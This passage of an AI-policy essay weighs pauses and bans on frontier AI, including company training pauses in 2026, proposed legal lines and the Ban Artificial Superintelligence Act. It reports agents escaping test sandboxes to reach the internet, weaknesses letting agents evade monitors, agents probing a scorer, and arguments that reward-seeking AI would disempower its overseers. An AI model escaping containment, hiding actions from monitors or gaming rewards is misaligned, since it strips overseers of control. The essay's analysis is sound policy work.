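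Häggström's arithmetic is harder to dismiss. Anthropic has promised, as an experiment, that for 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier, it won't use that model for research on making future models more capable. Häggström supposes that six more generations remain before people lose control. Six 14-day waits would add up to 84 days, and a full extra year would take 26 generations. The 60 to 90 days that Amodei wants the law to require would add up to 360 to 540 days over six generations, which just reaches the extra year or two Amodei hopes for.

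Even these totals are correct only if each wait delays the next model by its full length. The real delay is probably shorter, since staff can continue capability research with older models during the wait.

Some writers want a permanent stop whether or not AI can be controlled. Obsolete's *We Should Stop, Not Slow, Our Obsolescence* describes the industry's aim as making people obsolete and argues that a pause button is not enough for such a project. This objection would apply even to perfectly controllable machines. Anyone who accepts it doesn't need the third or fourth premise, but does need to show that people would be worse off with machines that do their work.

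The Trump administration opposes both pacing and prohibition. Homeland Security News Wire reports that the president rejected a slowdown for fear of losing ground to China. Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* quotes him as saying that "whoever wins AI wins", and reports that the Chinese side dismissed Amodei's appeal as a "Cold War playbook". Trump's position also rests on a fear of something irreversible, that the country in second place can never catch up. That fear is a reason against a halt by one country alone, but a much weaker reason against a halt that also binds its rival. Winning would also be of little use to a country that couldn't control the AI it had built.

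The elections of November 2026 haven't removed this obstacle. Rob Wiblin, who hosts a podcast for the career-advice organisation 80,000 Hours, counts at least 250 Democratic seats in the new House of Representatives and 56 in the Senate. Overriding a presidential veto takes 290 votes in the House and 67 in the Senate, so even a united Democratic Party would need up to 40 Republican representatives and 11 Republican senators. Wiblin cites a finding that 67% of Americans think AI is advancing too quickly and 2% too slowly, but he doubts that Congress yet has the votes for rules strong enough to matter. He expects "ban superintelligence" to become the public slogan after another frightening incident, though his own minimum demand is a slowdown while models are near human level.

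### The companies' own pauses

The only recent examples of a halt at a frontier company are from 2026, when OpenAI and Anthropic each stopped some work. The table includes pretraining, the first main stage of training, in which a model learns from a very large amount of text and other data.

| Company and time | What stopped | What continued | Length |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, announced 18 August | Reinforcement learning on its latest models intended for release | Other work that met tighter security rules | Two weeks |
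| OpenAI, until 28 August | Its largest planned frontier reinforcement learning run | Smaller training runs and evaluations | More than two weeks |
| OpenAI, September to 1 October | Reinforcement learning and internal use of frontier models | Tests in which agents tried to escape | 11 days |
| Anthropic, November to January 2027 (planned) | Pretraining of its next model | Small-scale internal research | At least six weeks |

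None of these halted a type of AI. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) describes the August measure as a pause in some aspects of training. Anthropic's delay applies to one future model, and the company released new versions of two others in November, according to Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*.

The pauses give the fourth premise some support. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* reports that Anthropic used the delay to move staff to security work and to find and fix more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* reports that during OpenAI's September pause, agents testing the company's defences found unknown software flaws that let them escape their isolated environments and reach the live internet.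 OpenAI then repaired the flaws, which it might not have found so soon if training had continued.

These results are mainly about barriers around the models, though. They show that escape can be made harder in a few weeks, but not that a few weeks, or even years, would be enough to establish that people can direct a more capable system. The number of flaws fixed also doesn't show how many remain.

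In each case, the company that started the pause decided, or will decide, when to end it. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* states that the large run restarted once the company's own new safety and security requirements were in place. OpenAI ended its September pause on 1 October but didn't announce this until 23 October, so the public couldn't object for three weeks. One reason it gave for resuming was that it had found no route to the internet that agents could trivially exploit while hiding from the monitors.

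Outsiders had little chance to check. According to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026), METR and Redwood Research reported on 22 October that an earlier review of OpenAI had found several weaknesses. One could have let agents keep hundreds of their actions unmonitored. OpenAI told the two groups it had patched every weakness that affected its production safeguards, but they hadn't verified the repairs.

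Anthropic's delay is even harder to check, because nobody outside the company had seen the original November date. Tech Trenches notes that the prospectus for Anthropic's stock-market listing had already disclosed a delay of more than a month. A false statement there carries legal risk, so the delay was probably real, but the prospectus doesn't establish its exact length. Anthropic will extend the delay beyond January if it isn't satisfied with its own progress. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) quotes Amodei calling six weeks "very substantial" in a race whose leaders are rarely more than a few months apart.

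Promises to pause have proved less dependable than actual pauses. In a letter of 10 August, Senator Sanders (2026) asked three companies to stop and quoted their earlier statements. Anthropic had committed in 2023 to pause whenever its ability to build larger models outran its ability to follow its safety procedures. OpenAI had said in 2025 that it would halt further development at a "critical" level of capability until strong safeguards were in place.

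By then, Anthropic had withdrawn its pledge. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reports that the company did so in February 2026, in an update to its Responsible Scaling Policy, the document that sets its safety rules. Anthropic's reasoning was about what happens if one developer pauses alone. OpenAI similarly said in 2025 that it might relax its requirements if a competitor released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards.

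Nine months after dropping the pledge, Anthropic delayed its next model anyway. A company can pause without having promised to, and it can withdraw a promise that becomes burdensome, so customers and competitors can't base their plans on voluntary pauses or promises. A legal duty would at least require the company to persuade someone else before changing the rule.

People also disagree about whether companies should stop on their own. Scott Alexander supports a global pause but opposes what he calls SURA, short for "stop unilaterally and raise awareness". According to thezvi's summary in *Scott Alexander’s Against SURA Seems Deeply Confused*, Alexander argues that a global pause probably won't happen, and that the world will then depend on having people inside the companies who care about alignment. Under SURA, those people would quit. Thezvi answers that anyone helping to build something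 that might kill everyone needs a very good reason to continue, and that public resignations have clearly worked as warnings. Both writers want governments to impose a common halt, which would spare employees the choice of whether to quit.

### How would a halt end?

A law that imposes a halt has to name who may lift it. Companies have an interest in resuming, as their own pauses illustrate. The 2025 statement makes scientific consensus the condition for lifting a halt, but no official can declare that a consensus exists. A specialised agency could weigh technical evidence, but elected legislators have a better claim to decide how much risk the public should bear. It would be sensible for the legislature to set the standard and the agency to judge whether the evidence meets it.

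Developers must be able to meet the standard. Because there are limits to what can be proved about an AI system, a law that required complete certainty might never approve a frontier model. The law could instead require that a system stop on command in an agreed share of cases, that outsiders confirm this, and that evaluators be able to tell whether the system recognises their tests.

Lifting the halt in steps would also provide the testing exception that any such law needs. The agency could allow one contained training run slightly above the present frontier, then use the result to decide whether to allow the next. If the evidence at any step was bad, the agency would keep the halt in place at that point.

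The evidence needed to lift a halt may also never appear, and some opponents fear that a temporary halt would become permanent. Supporters can reply that the original reason for the halt still applies if nobody has shown that the systems can be controlled. That is true, but officials might also keep a halt after good evidence has appeared, because they could be blamed for a catastrophe if they lifted it wrongly and would hardly ever be blamed for cures that were not developed during the halt.

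An expiry date would prevent a halt from lasting through inertia, but developers could wait for that date without producing any evidence. A halt that continued by default would keep pressure on them to produce it. To guard against inertia, a law could require the agency to publish its reasons for the halt every year and the legislature to vote on them.

Amodei's plan has the same gap, though it is less visible. He would let an agency substantially increase the 60-to-90-day waiting period. Unless the law set a maximum, the agency could impose an indefinite moratorium on using new models to build better ones by repeatedly extending the wait, although Amodei calls pausing AI development "infeasible and undesirable".

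## Which types of AI would be banned and which allowed?

A partial ban needs a test for which systems are illegal, preferably one that developers can apply before they spend a billion dollars building a system. Researchers and campaigners have proposed tests based on a system's design, its combination of traits, its dangerous abilities, the computation used to train it and the purpose it serves. Inspectors can apply some of these before training starts, but those tests reveal little about what the finished system will do. The tests that measure the danger most directly can be used only after the system has been built.

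### Agents that plan far ahead

*Regulating advanced artificial agents* (Cohen, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) addresses AI systems that nobody can test safely, and proposes banning sufficiently capable "long-term planning agents". Kraus, who hosts the Center for AI Policy Podcast, read out the paper's definition when he interviewed Cohen: an algorithm designed to produce plans and to prefer whichever plan it expects to serve a given goal better over a long period. An agent told to maximise a company's share price over ten years would qualify, but a program that schedules a factory's deliveries for the next hour doesn't plan far enough ahead.

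Their reason is that an advanced agent that aims to collect as much reward as it can would do better if the people running it couldn't interfere, since they might withhold the reward. In the full argument, Cohen also assumes that the agent understands the world at least as well as people do, that it considers tampering with the source of its reward, and that a takeover is possible.

The weak step in the argument is the assumption that a system trained with rewards will seek reward. Cohen concedes that many people would refuse a machine that gave them any experience they chose, and that nobody understands the brain well enough to explain why. He still thinks advanced reinforcement learners are much more likely than people to seek reward for its own sake. The July attack on Hugging Face partly fits his view, since most of the agents were trying to learn how the scorer worked, but one badly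 designed test is weak evidence for a claim about all advanced agents.

Cohen and colleagues also want strict controls on the resources needed to build these agents. They would treat a system as dangerously capable if the resources used to train it could give it dangerous abilities. Regulators could therefore decide whether to ban a system before it is trained, without relying on tests that it might recognise. Cohen admits that the ban would cover some harmless systems. He suggests listing the abilities an agent would need to escape, then estimating how much computation it takes to produce them, but he has no firm figure.

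Cohen would exempt systems that purely imitate people. Such a system may do superhuman calculations to predict what a person would write, but the resulting text is only about as clever as that person. However, *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025), which presents the views of Yoshua Bengio, a co-author of the 2024 article, warns that even an AI that only imitates human goals could outperform people, because it can run many copies of itself and pass information between them very quickly. The exemption would now cover few frontier models, since developers also train them with reinforcement learning.

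A planner might also emerge from many interacting systems that don't plan, a possibility the philosopher Joe Carlsmith allows for in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022). He also thinks it an open question whether AlphaStar, which plays the strategy game StarCraft, really represents the long-term consequences of its moves. Inspectors could avoid that question by looking only at what the developer designed the system to do, but then a planner that nobody designed to plan would be legal.

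### Levels of autonomy

Mitchell, Ghosh and colleagues (2025), in *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed*, base their line on how much of a program's behaviour the AI model decides. They distinguish five levels, which a shop's email software can illustrate:

1. A simple processor only produces text, such as a summary of a customer's email.
2. A router chooses between paths that a programmer wrote, such as sending the email to refunds or to complaints.
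3. A tool-calling system chooses a function and its inputs, such as looking up a particular order.
4. A multi-step agent decides which of the available functions to use, in what order and when to stop.
5. A fully autonomous agent writes new code and runs it.

People decide which functions exist at every level below the fifth. Mitchell and colleagues argue that a fifth-level agent, which is free to write and run any code, could override human control. They want developers to build only semi-autonomous systems. Their evidence is a list of benefits and risks drawn from product descriptions, industry surveys and research. It gives good reasons to expect more harm at higher levels but doesn't measure how much more.

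The top level is hard to define. Taken literally, it includes any coding assistant that writes a small program and tests it by running it. Mitchell and colleagues narrow it to systems that can write and run code "beyond predefined constraints". But OpenAI had put the July agents in an isolated environment, which is a predefined constraint, so they counted as fully autonomous under this definition only if someone had foreseen that they could get out. The levels also ignore how much harm an agent could do. A fourth-level agent that can make bank transfers may do far more damage than a fifth-level agent on a computer with no network connection.

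Osogami (2025), in *AI Agents Should be Regulated*, proposes measuring autonomy by the number of actions an agent takes in a row without human involvement. He argues that people can recognise and exclude harmful single actions, but can't be sure that a sequence of thousands or millions of optimised actions is safe. Under his simplest rule, the regulator allows sequences of T actions once experience shows that every sequence of up to T − 1 actions has very low risk. If sequences of T actions also prove safe, the limit rises to T + 1.

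The rule's advantage is that inspectors can count actions without understanding the agent's surroundings. But gathering enough experience is slow. By the calculation used earlier for clean test records, it takes about three million runs without harm to show with 95% confidence that sequences of a given length cause serious harm less than once in a million runs. Osogami himself mentions that an agent might behave well until a date it has chosen in advance, in which case even those runs would prove little. A single action can also start a long chain of events, for example if the agent launches another program that keeps running.

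### Three traits together

*Keep the Future Human* (Aguirre, 2025) would ban AI systems that combine high autonomy, high generality and high intelligence. A driverless car is autonomous and competent but can only drive, while a chatbot that answers questions on any subject is general and knowledgeable but waits for instructions. Aguirre, who co-founded the Future of Life Institute, thinks the danger comes from systems that match or exceed the best humans in all three traits, because they could replace people entirely.

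He proposes four measures. Developers would have to report the computation they use, and governments would set hard caps on computation for training AI systems and for running them. The cap on running is meant to stop systems from operating too fast for people to follow. Developers of systems with all three traits would face strict liability, which means they would have to pay for harm even if they weren't careless. Makers of more limited systems would get some legal protection. The most capable systems would need extensive guarantees of safety and controllability before anyone could develop or deploy them, while weaker or more specialised ones would face lighter rules.

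This has an advantage over a single cut-off because a company can reduce its legal burden by giving up one trait. For example, a medical company might remove its system's ability to act alone and keep everything that makes it good at diagnosis.

The weakness is that some traits are easier to add than others. Making a narrow system general usually means training a new model, whereas a customer can make a general model more autonomous in an afternoon by connecting it to other software. A chatbot that only just qualifies as permitted when it is sold may therefore stop qualifying later. The traits are also hard to measure separately. Most tests of agents record how often the agents finish a task, so a high score may reflect skill, autonomy or both.

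### Dangerous abilities and behaviour

The *Global Call for AI Red Lines*, launched at the United Nations in September 2025, asks governments to agree by the end of 2026 on things that AI must never do or be used for. More than 300 prominent people have signed it, including Yampolskiy. The call doesn't endorse any particular red line, but the campaign gives examples of two kinds. Some concern uses of AI, such as launching nuclear weapons or running mass surveillance. Others concern the behavior or capabilities of AI systems, such as helping to develop weapons of mass destruction or copying themselves without permission.

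One example, which comes close to a rule about controllability, would prohibit developing AI systems that people can't immediately shut down after losing meaningful control of them. Which systems it covers, especially among open-weight models, would again depend on who must be able to shut them down.

Critics have complained that the call omits the main thing, where the lines are. Segerie, one of its lead organisers, answers that the exact wording is "pretty finicky" and must come from dedicated negotiations. Leaving the wording open probably helped attract signatories who would have disagreed about any particular text. The organisers report that the same six areas of risk, including loss of control and offensive cyber abilities, came up at each of their workshops. This suggests some agreement, but people who attend a workshop on red lines are likely to favour them, and it is much easier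 to agree on an area of risk than on a rule.

What these examples would ban depends heavily on their wording. The line on self-improvement covers only systems that replicate or significantly improve themselves "without explicit human authorization", so a company could make recursive self-improvement legal by having a manager approve it. Another line would ban the uncontrolled release of cyber agents that find and exploit unknown software flaws faster than defenders can repair them. A model could cross that line without changing if defenders became slower. The World Economic Forum (2025), which gives unauthorised self-replication and breaking into computers as examples, acknowledges that such lines are difficult to define, follow and enforce.

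Another difficulty is that regulators usually discover an ability only after training, if their tests reveal it at all. IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on Red Lines in Artificial Intelligence*, written by participants in a series of international meetings of AI scientists, would require developers to show convincingly that their systems won't cross the red lines, through thorough testing, quantitative guarantees or mathematical proofs. Regulators then wouldn't have to find every hidden ability themselves, but developers would face the same limits on what tests and proofs can show.

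### Training compute as a stand-in

A compute threshold avoids the question of what a system can do by setting a legal trigger at a given amount of training compute. Developers can estimate this amount in advance with a rule that Osogami cites:

C ≈ 6 × N × D

Here C is the number of operations, N is the number of weights in the model and D is the number of tokens (words or pieces of words) in the training data. The formula multiplies by 6 because processing one token takes about two operations per weight, and working out how to adjust the weights takes about four more. Meta's Llama 3.1 has 405 billion weights and was trained on about 15 trillion tokens, so its training took roughly 3.6 × 10^25 operations.

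That is above the threshold of 10^25 floating-point operations, beyond which the EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model has high-impact capabilities. The Act doesn't ban such models but gives their providers extra duties, such as technical documentation. Meta could have stayed below the threshold by training a model with about 110 billion weights on the same data.

The argument for sorting AI systems by compute is that, among models of similar design, more compute has generally produced more capable systems. Osogami accepts this and concedes that researchers have no better way to estimate the most extreme risks. But he also reports criticism that thresholds such as 10^25 and 10^26 are arbitrary, and any fixed number becomes outdated as training methods improve.

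He also stresses that a system can gain ability from computation done after training. Suppose a model finds a way into a protected server in 1% of its attempts. If 300 copies try independently, the chance that at least one succeeds is about 95% (1 − 0.99^300), with no further training. The seemingly natural remedy of limiting the computation used to run a model would be hard to apply, because copies can work for different owners and an agent can save the results of one run for the next. Some agents also keep learning while they work, so it isn't clear where training ends.

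A threshold works much better for deciding which models to examine closely than for deciding which to ban. If a harmless model crosses the threshold, the developer loses some weeks to extra tests, but would lose the whole product to a ban.

### Forbidden uses

Article 5 of the EU's AI Act already bans some AI practices. Faisal (2026), in *EU Bans AI 'Nudify' Apps and Non-Consensual Sexual Deepfakes From December 2*, counts eight that have been illegal since February 2025:

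- manipulating people in harmful ways, for example with techniques they aren't aware of
- exploiting weaknesses due to age, disability or poverty
- certain kinds of social scoring
- predicting that someone will commit a crime solely from their profile or personality
- building face-recognition databases by indiscriminately collecting pictures from the internet or security cameras
- inferring emotions at work or in education, except for medical or safety reasons
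- sorting people by their biometric data to infer such things as race or religion
- identifying people in public places in real time for law enforcement, with some exceptions

Most of these would be illegal even if the AI worked perfectly and its operator fully controlled it, because the legislators objected to what people do with the system.

Two further bans began to apply on 2 December 2026. One covers AI systems that produce realistic intimate or sexual images, video or audio of identifiable people without their consent, and the other covers systems that produce child sexual abuse material (European Commission, *AI Act ban on nudification apps starts applying*, 2026). Companies that break them face fines of up to €35 million or 7% of worldwide annual turnover (The Brussels Times, *EU bans non-consensual AI-generated nudes amid gender violence pushback*, 2026).

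The new bans come closer to a rule about control. The amendment, whose text is in the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), makes it illegal to sell a system intended to produce such material. It also makes it illegal to sell a general image generator if it can produce the material foreseeably and repeatedly without significant technical modification, and lacks reasonable and adequate safeguards that reliably prevent this and correct misuse. *EU ban on AI nudification apps takes effect* (Kitson, 2026) gives safe prompt design and abuse detection as examples of safeguards. Whether a model is legal to sell can therefore depend on its safeguards.

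This shows that legislators can write a ban that depends on a developer's control over a product. But the law doesn't give a number for "reliably", and the Commission is taking comments on its draft guidelines until 8 January 2027, more than five weeks after the bans took effect. The exception for significant modification may also cause disputes about open-weight models, if someone with modest skills can remove the filters. A German think tank found that nine of the ten most popular websites for digitally undressing people were still accessible in the EU on the bans' first day, according to a Politico report cited in UA.News' *EU ban on sexualized deepfakes takes effect*.

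Bans on uses do not cover systems that cause harm while nobody is using them for a forbidden purpose. None of the practices in Article 5 describes what OpenAI's agents did during a test the company's staff ran in July. The Act also exempts most research and testing before a product goes on sale, so it would do little about a system that escapes from its developer's laboratory.

| Line | What regulators measure | When they can measure it | What slips through |
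|---|---|---|---|
| Long-term planning agents (Cohen and colleagues) | Design, training method and resources | Before training | Planners assembled from parts that weren't designed to plan |
| Fully autonomous agents (Mitchell and colleagues) | Whether the system can write and run its own code outside set limits | After training, once someone has built the surrounding software | Agents with a fixed set of powerful tools |
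| Long unsupervised action (Osogami) | Number of actions in a row | In use | Single actions with lasting effects |
| Three traits together (Aguirre) | Autonomy, generality and intelligence, plus computation | Planned computation before training, traits after it | Systems that gain the third trait after sale |
| Dangerous abilities (red lines) | Test results and incidents | After training and in use | Abilities that the tests don't reveal |
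| Training compute | Number of operations | Before training | Smaller models that gain ability from heavy computation in use |
| Forbidden uses (Article 5) | Purpose and, for the newest bans, safeguards | At sale and in use | Escapes and accidents during development |

Legislators can combine these lines. For example, a compute threshold could determine which planned models need a licence, and tests for dangerous abilities could determine whether the developer may release them. The tests would catch some models that were wrongly allowed into training, but they would miss small models that never needed a licence.

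### What would stay legal

Permitted systems include narrow ones, even those much better than people at their task. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* argues that a developer who chooses the field carefully can leave out expertise that would help a system escape, such as persuasion and hacking. An AI that designs enzymes would then be extremely useful but unable to escape by itself. The paper warns, as Yampolskiy does, that narrow systems might combine their skills, and adds that one might find a way to create a more capable version of itself.

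A narrow system can still be dangerous. A program that only designs nerve agents is narrow, and its owner may control it completely. A ban only on uncontrollable systems would leave it legal, so governments would need a separate rule against dangerous abilities or uses.

Aguirre wants companies to build what he calls "Tool AI", which helps people with their work without combining all three traits. These tools can be very capable, as long as their makers keep them controllable in proportion to their capability. He expects them to transform medicine, science and education.

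Bengio's "Scientist AI" is a more specific design, with one part that would produce theories to explain data and another that would use those theories to answer questions. Both would track uncertainty. A hospital might ask it how likely a drug is to damage the liver. The system would estimate the probability but have no goal of its own, such as getting the drug approved or pleasing the doctor. Bengio also hopes such a system could check the proposed actions of AI agents and block the dangerous ones.

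Cohen has proposed an agent that could also stay legal. It works with a person in a sealed room and pursues only the reward it gets before the door opens, so it would gain nothing from its advice's effects on the outside world, even if it understood them. Cohen accepts that businesses would find this inconvenient, because the agent couldn't take part in fast-moving work outside the room. The design also depends on training that produces an agent without longer-term aims.

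### When a tool becomes an agent

The program that turns a question-answering model into an agent can be very short. It repeats three steps:

1. It sends the model a goal and a record of what has happened so far, and asks what to do next.
2. It carries out the answer, for example by running a command or sending an email.
3. It adds the result to the record and returns to the first step, unless the model has answered that the goal is complete.

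Mitchell and colleagues sketch such a loop in two lines of code. An inspector who had approved the model as a tool could examine it again and find no difference.

How well the loop works depends on the model. If each step has a 99% chance of being right and the agent can't repair its mistakes, a task of 100 steps succeeds about 37% of the time. At 99.9% per step, it succeeds about 90% of the time. If the developer improves the underlying model, a customer's clumsy agent could therefore become effective overnight with no other change.

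Even a Scientist AI could become part of an agent. A customer could repeatedly ask it which action is most likely to achieve some distant goal, then take that action. The combined system would choose plans by how well they serve a long-term goal, which is what Cohen and colleagues want to prohibit. A careful customer could also ask whether each action would make the system harder to switch off, and not take it if so. The answers would be more trustworthy from a Scientist AI than from a model with its own reasons to deceive, but the customer would not have to ask.

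In an online discussion of *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, someone objected that the distinction between reinforcement learning agents and a Scientist AI no longer holds at high levels of capability. Another participant replied that the danger is a matter of degree, and is greater when developers train a system on the results of its actions, when those results take longer to appear, and when more of the outside world affects them. On this view, a question-answering model run in a loop is less dangerous than an equally capable model that learned by running a company for years. That seems plausible because the first model has had no practice at getting results in the world, though it might learn much of the same from what people have written.

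A permitted model is therefore most likely to stay out of the banned category if it lacks an ability that a banned system needs. Running an enzyme designer in a loop, for example, just produces more enzyme designs. With a general question-answering model, it depends on who controls access. A company that runs the model on its own servers can look for customers who are running it in a loop and cut them off, although some will disguise what they are doing. If the company has published the weights, it can't cut off people who run the model on their own computers.

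The EU's new bans suggest one way to divide responsibility between sellers and users. Sellers are responsible for what a product readily does without significant modification, and users are responsible only if they use it for the forbidden purpose. A similar law on agents could require developers to stop a general model from working easily as a long-term planner, and punish customers who build one from it anyway. But prosecuting a customer afterwards is useful only if people can still stop the agent they built.

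## What do the bills of 2026 prohibit, and do their definitions hold?

The broadest American bill of 2026, the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, would permanently outlaw superintelligence, outlaw any system that shows one of several warning signs, and pause work on the largest models. Its definitions work well for extreme cases but badly for today's frontier models, which are close to meeting them or, on some readings, already do. The MP who introduced a British bill the same month has instead defined superintelligence by the harm it could do to a state.

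### The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act

Senator Sanders introduced the Senate version, S. 5493, on 23 September. Representative Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat who chairs the Congressional Progressive Caucus, introduced the House version, H.R. 10538, the next day.

The bill would permanently ban superintelligence. Stan (2026), in *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators*, reports that the bill text counts a system as superintelligence if it beats human cognitive performance in most domains or tasks, or if it could plan and carry out the destruction or disempowerment of humanity. Nobody could develop, deploy, acquire or distribute such a system, according to Tom's Guide's *A new bill could ban powerful AI in the US*.

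The pause applies to "advanced" systems, those trained with 10^25 operations or more. During the pause, companies could not train, modify or fine-tune (train further for a particular job) these systems, or deploy any they had not yet released, according to The Standard's *Democrat calls for AI development pause and superintelligence ban*. The pause would start at once and last until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence was fully staffed and had issued safety rules. After that, a company would need a federal charter to build or sell advanced AI. Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) reports that firms would also have to submit plans before development and get final approval before public release.

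The pause could therefore end without anyone showing that people can control these systems. Its length would depend on how quickly officials set up a department whose head the president appoints. A president who disliked the department could prolong the pause by nominating nobody. Hiring quickly and accepting weak rules could shorten it.

Once established, the department could order companies to change or disable a dangerous system, or to disconnect it from the internet. It would also supervise the destruction of any superintelligence.

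The government could dissolve a company that broke the law and confiscate its assets, according to *美國民主黨擬推法案永久禁超級AI 違規比照核武級可囚20年*, an article from the Hong Kong news site HK01. Decision-makers, and individuals outside any company, could go to prison for up to 20 years, while employees who make no decisions could face a ten-year ban from the industry. The first announcement from Sen. Bernie Sanders' office, *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, compares the prison terms to existing penalties for unlawfully developing nuclear weapons.

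Prosecutors would only need to show recklessness, which in American criminal law usually means knowing about a substantial risk and ignoring it. A manager who knew that a planned model might count as superintelligence could risk prison by going ahead. Supporters may see this as an advantage, because companies would avoid building anything close to what the ban covers. But the ban's practical effect depends heavily on its definitions, because the vaguer they are, the more models companies would have to avoid.

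### How the definition changed in three weeks

The sponsors changed what the bill would ban between announcing it on 3 September and introducing it on 23 September. *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, the one-page summary Sanders and Casar published with the announcement, defined superintelligence as AI that can "match or exceed" human cognitive performance across "a broad range of domains or tasks", or that someone could easily modify to do so. Their later release, reprinted in Orlando Advocate's *Sanders, Casar Introduce Legislation to Create New Federal Agency*, covers AI that exceeds human performance "across most domains" and doesn't mention systems that someone could easily modify to reach that level.

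Suppose a model does at least as well as people at 60 of 100 kinds of cognitive work and is better than them at 30 of those. The first definition would ban it, because 60 kinds are surely a broad range. The second would allow it, because 30 is far short of most. Both would ban a model that was better than people at 70 of the 100.

The difference between the two definitions could determine whether the ban covers a product already on sale. Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) reports that OpenAI released its Astra model the day the sponsors announced the ban, and that the company's president, Greg Brockman, said it could be powerful enough to qualify as AGI. If Brockman was right, Astra would fall under the first definition, which describes a system that does most cognitive work about as well as people. The second definition requires a system to do more than match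 people.

The sponsors probably improved the bill by raising the threshold, since the first version would have banned AGI while calling it superintelligence. But neither version specifies which humans the system must outperform. The typical adult can't translate Portuguese, prove a theorem or read an X-ray, so today's chatbots may already outperform that person in most academic subjects. If the comparison is with the best specialist in each field, a system could transform the economy before it met the definition. The Future of Life Institute's 2025 statement avoided this ambiguity by requiring that a system outperform all humans.

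The meaning of "most domains" also depends on how someone counts domains. Suppose a system beats people at mathematics, programming and translation but loses to them at negotiation, long-term planning and judging character. That is three domains out of six, which isn't most. If an official splits mathematics into algebra, geometry and statistics, the same system wins in five out of eight and becomes illegal. Real models have similarly uneven abilities, so disputes over counting would be common. A law could settle them with an official list of domains, but developers might then train their models to fail in a few of them.

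The clause about easy modification was meant to stop a company from, for example, building a superintelligence, adding a filter that makes it refuse half the questions in a test, and claiming that the product is legal. But how easy a modification is depends on who makes it and when. An engineer who has a model's weights can remove a filter that an ordinary customer can't. A method published next year may also make a difficult change simple, so a legal product could become illegal under the clause without anyone having changed it.

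The other half of the definition, about disempowering humanity, also changed. The first summary included systems able to do this by "overthrowing or undermining" the U.S. government, while the later release mentions only overthrowing it. The shorter wording is safer, because someone could argue that a program that writes false rumours about an election undermines a government. The fall of one government is still an odd example of disempowering humanity, since nearly eight billion people live under others.

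This half of the definition helps with systems that have uneven abilities, because a system that is bad at most human work might still be able to disable a country's power grid. But nobody can test directly whether a system could overthrow a government. Testers can see whether it breaks into a simulated network or persuades volunteers to lend it money. They would then have to judge whether such skills are enough to overthrow a government, and experts would disagree about that for the same reasons they disagree about the risk of AI catastrophe.

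### Warning signs that current products already show

The bill would also ban systems that are not superintelligent but have a "superintelligence precursor characteristic". Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026), an opinion piece in a libertarian magazine, reports that the bill applies this term to any characteristic that "could lead to" superintelligence and lists six. Between them, Reason, Roll Call and HK01 describe these:

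- automating or greatly accelerating AI research and development
- helping people design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons
- deceiving humans
- modifying its own functions
- carrying out unauthorised cyberattacks
- evading commands to shut down.

One of these traits is enough. Nobody could develop, possess, fund or deploy a system that had it, even inside a company.

Reason argues that this would outlaw the models that frontier laboratories have now, citing the sponsors' own statement in their September release that AI models "can automate research to build smarter AI" and can get around restrictions to hack into computers. The magazine also cites a November report in which METR estimated that Anthropic's models were getting better at clearly defined tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, mostly because AI was helping with the research. Whether doubling the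 pace counts as "greatly" accelerating research is debatable, but the bill would ban a capacity to automate research whether or not it made the research much faster.

This objection is strong, though it depends on what "automate" covers. If a system must be able to run the whole process of AI research, from choosing the question to training the next model, few people would claim that any product can. If automating part of the process is enough, the clause would cover much more than frontier models. Engineers have long used simple programs to try thousands of training settings and keep the best, which a researcher would otherwise do by hand.

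Casar described the dangerous ability more narrowly than the clause does, as "the capacity for AI to develop new AI instead of humans", which wouldn't cover a tool that helps human researchers work twice as fast. He also told reporters that the bill targets recursive self-improvement, which Common Dreams' *Sanders, Casar Unveil Bill to Ban AI Superintelligence* explains as AI models building more advanced versions of themselves without human input. According to Reason, the bill uses the term "recursive self-improvement" only once and never defines it.

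The trait of deceiving humans is even broader. If it refers to the capacity to deceive, it covers nearly all language models, because any model that can write a convincing villain can also lie convincingly. If it refers to a tendency to deceive people without being told to, inspectors could measure it and developers could reduce it. The kind of training that made OpenAI's o3 take fewer covert actions would then count in a developer's favour, although a judge would still have to decide what rate of deception was low enough.

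A similar problem arises with self-modification. An agent that writes a small program for converting dates and saves it for the next task has, in a modest sense, changed its own functions. According to Stan, the sponsors' section-by-section summary lists self-modification as a warning sign. That is a sensible use for such a broad trait, since a ban on it would cover useful office software.

The pause does not apply to products that companies have already released, and Tom's Guide says the bill would not automatically prohibit every existing chatbot. But the ban on precursors covers possession and deployment, so a chatbot that the pause does not affect could still be illegal. Anyone who had downloaded an open-weight model with one of the traits would also possess a banned system, as would a university that kept a deceptive model to study deception, unless the law exempted research.

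The sponsors may intend much of the precursor list's reach. Casar says the bill would "immediately halt" dangerous capabilities, and Sanders wants to stop companies from making their products more advanced. If so, critics can't fairly call that reach a drafting mistake. But the list, rather than the ban on superintelligence, would then be the most important part of the bill and have the largest effect on current products.

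### How many models does the pause cover?

The threshold for the pause is easier to apply, because a developer can calculate training compute. It is also low by current standards. By June 2025, Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks the industry, had counted more than 30 models above 10^25 operations from about a dozen developers, starting with GPT-4 in 2023. The number has certainly grown since. Any count relies partly on estimates, because companies often don't publish their training compute.

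A rough calculation shows why the number grows. One of Nvidia's H100 chips performs about 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second when training a model, so 10^25 operations take about 7 million chip-hours. At $2 an hour, that would cost roughly $14 million, which is a lot for a university but little for a large technology company. Newer chips do the same work for less.

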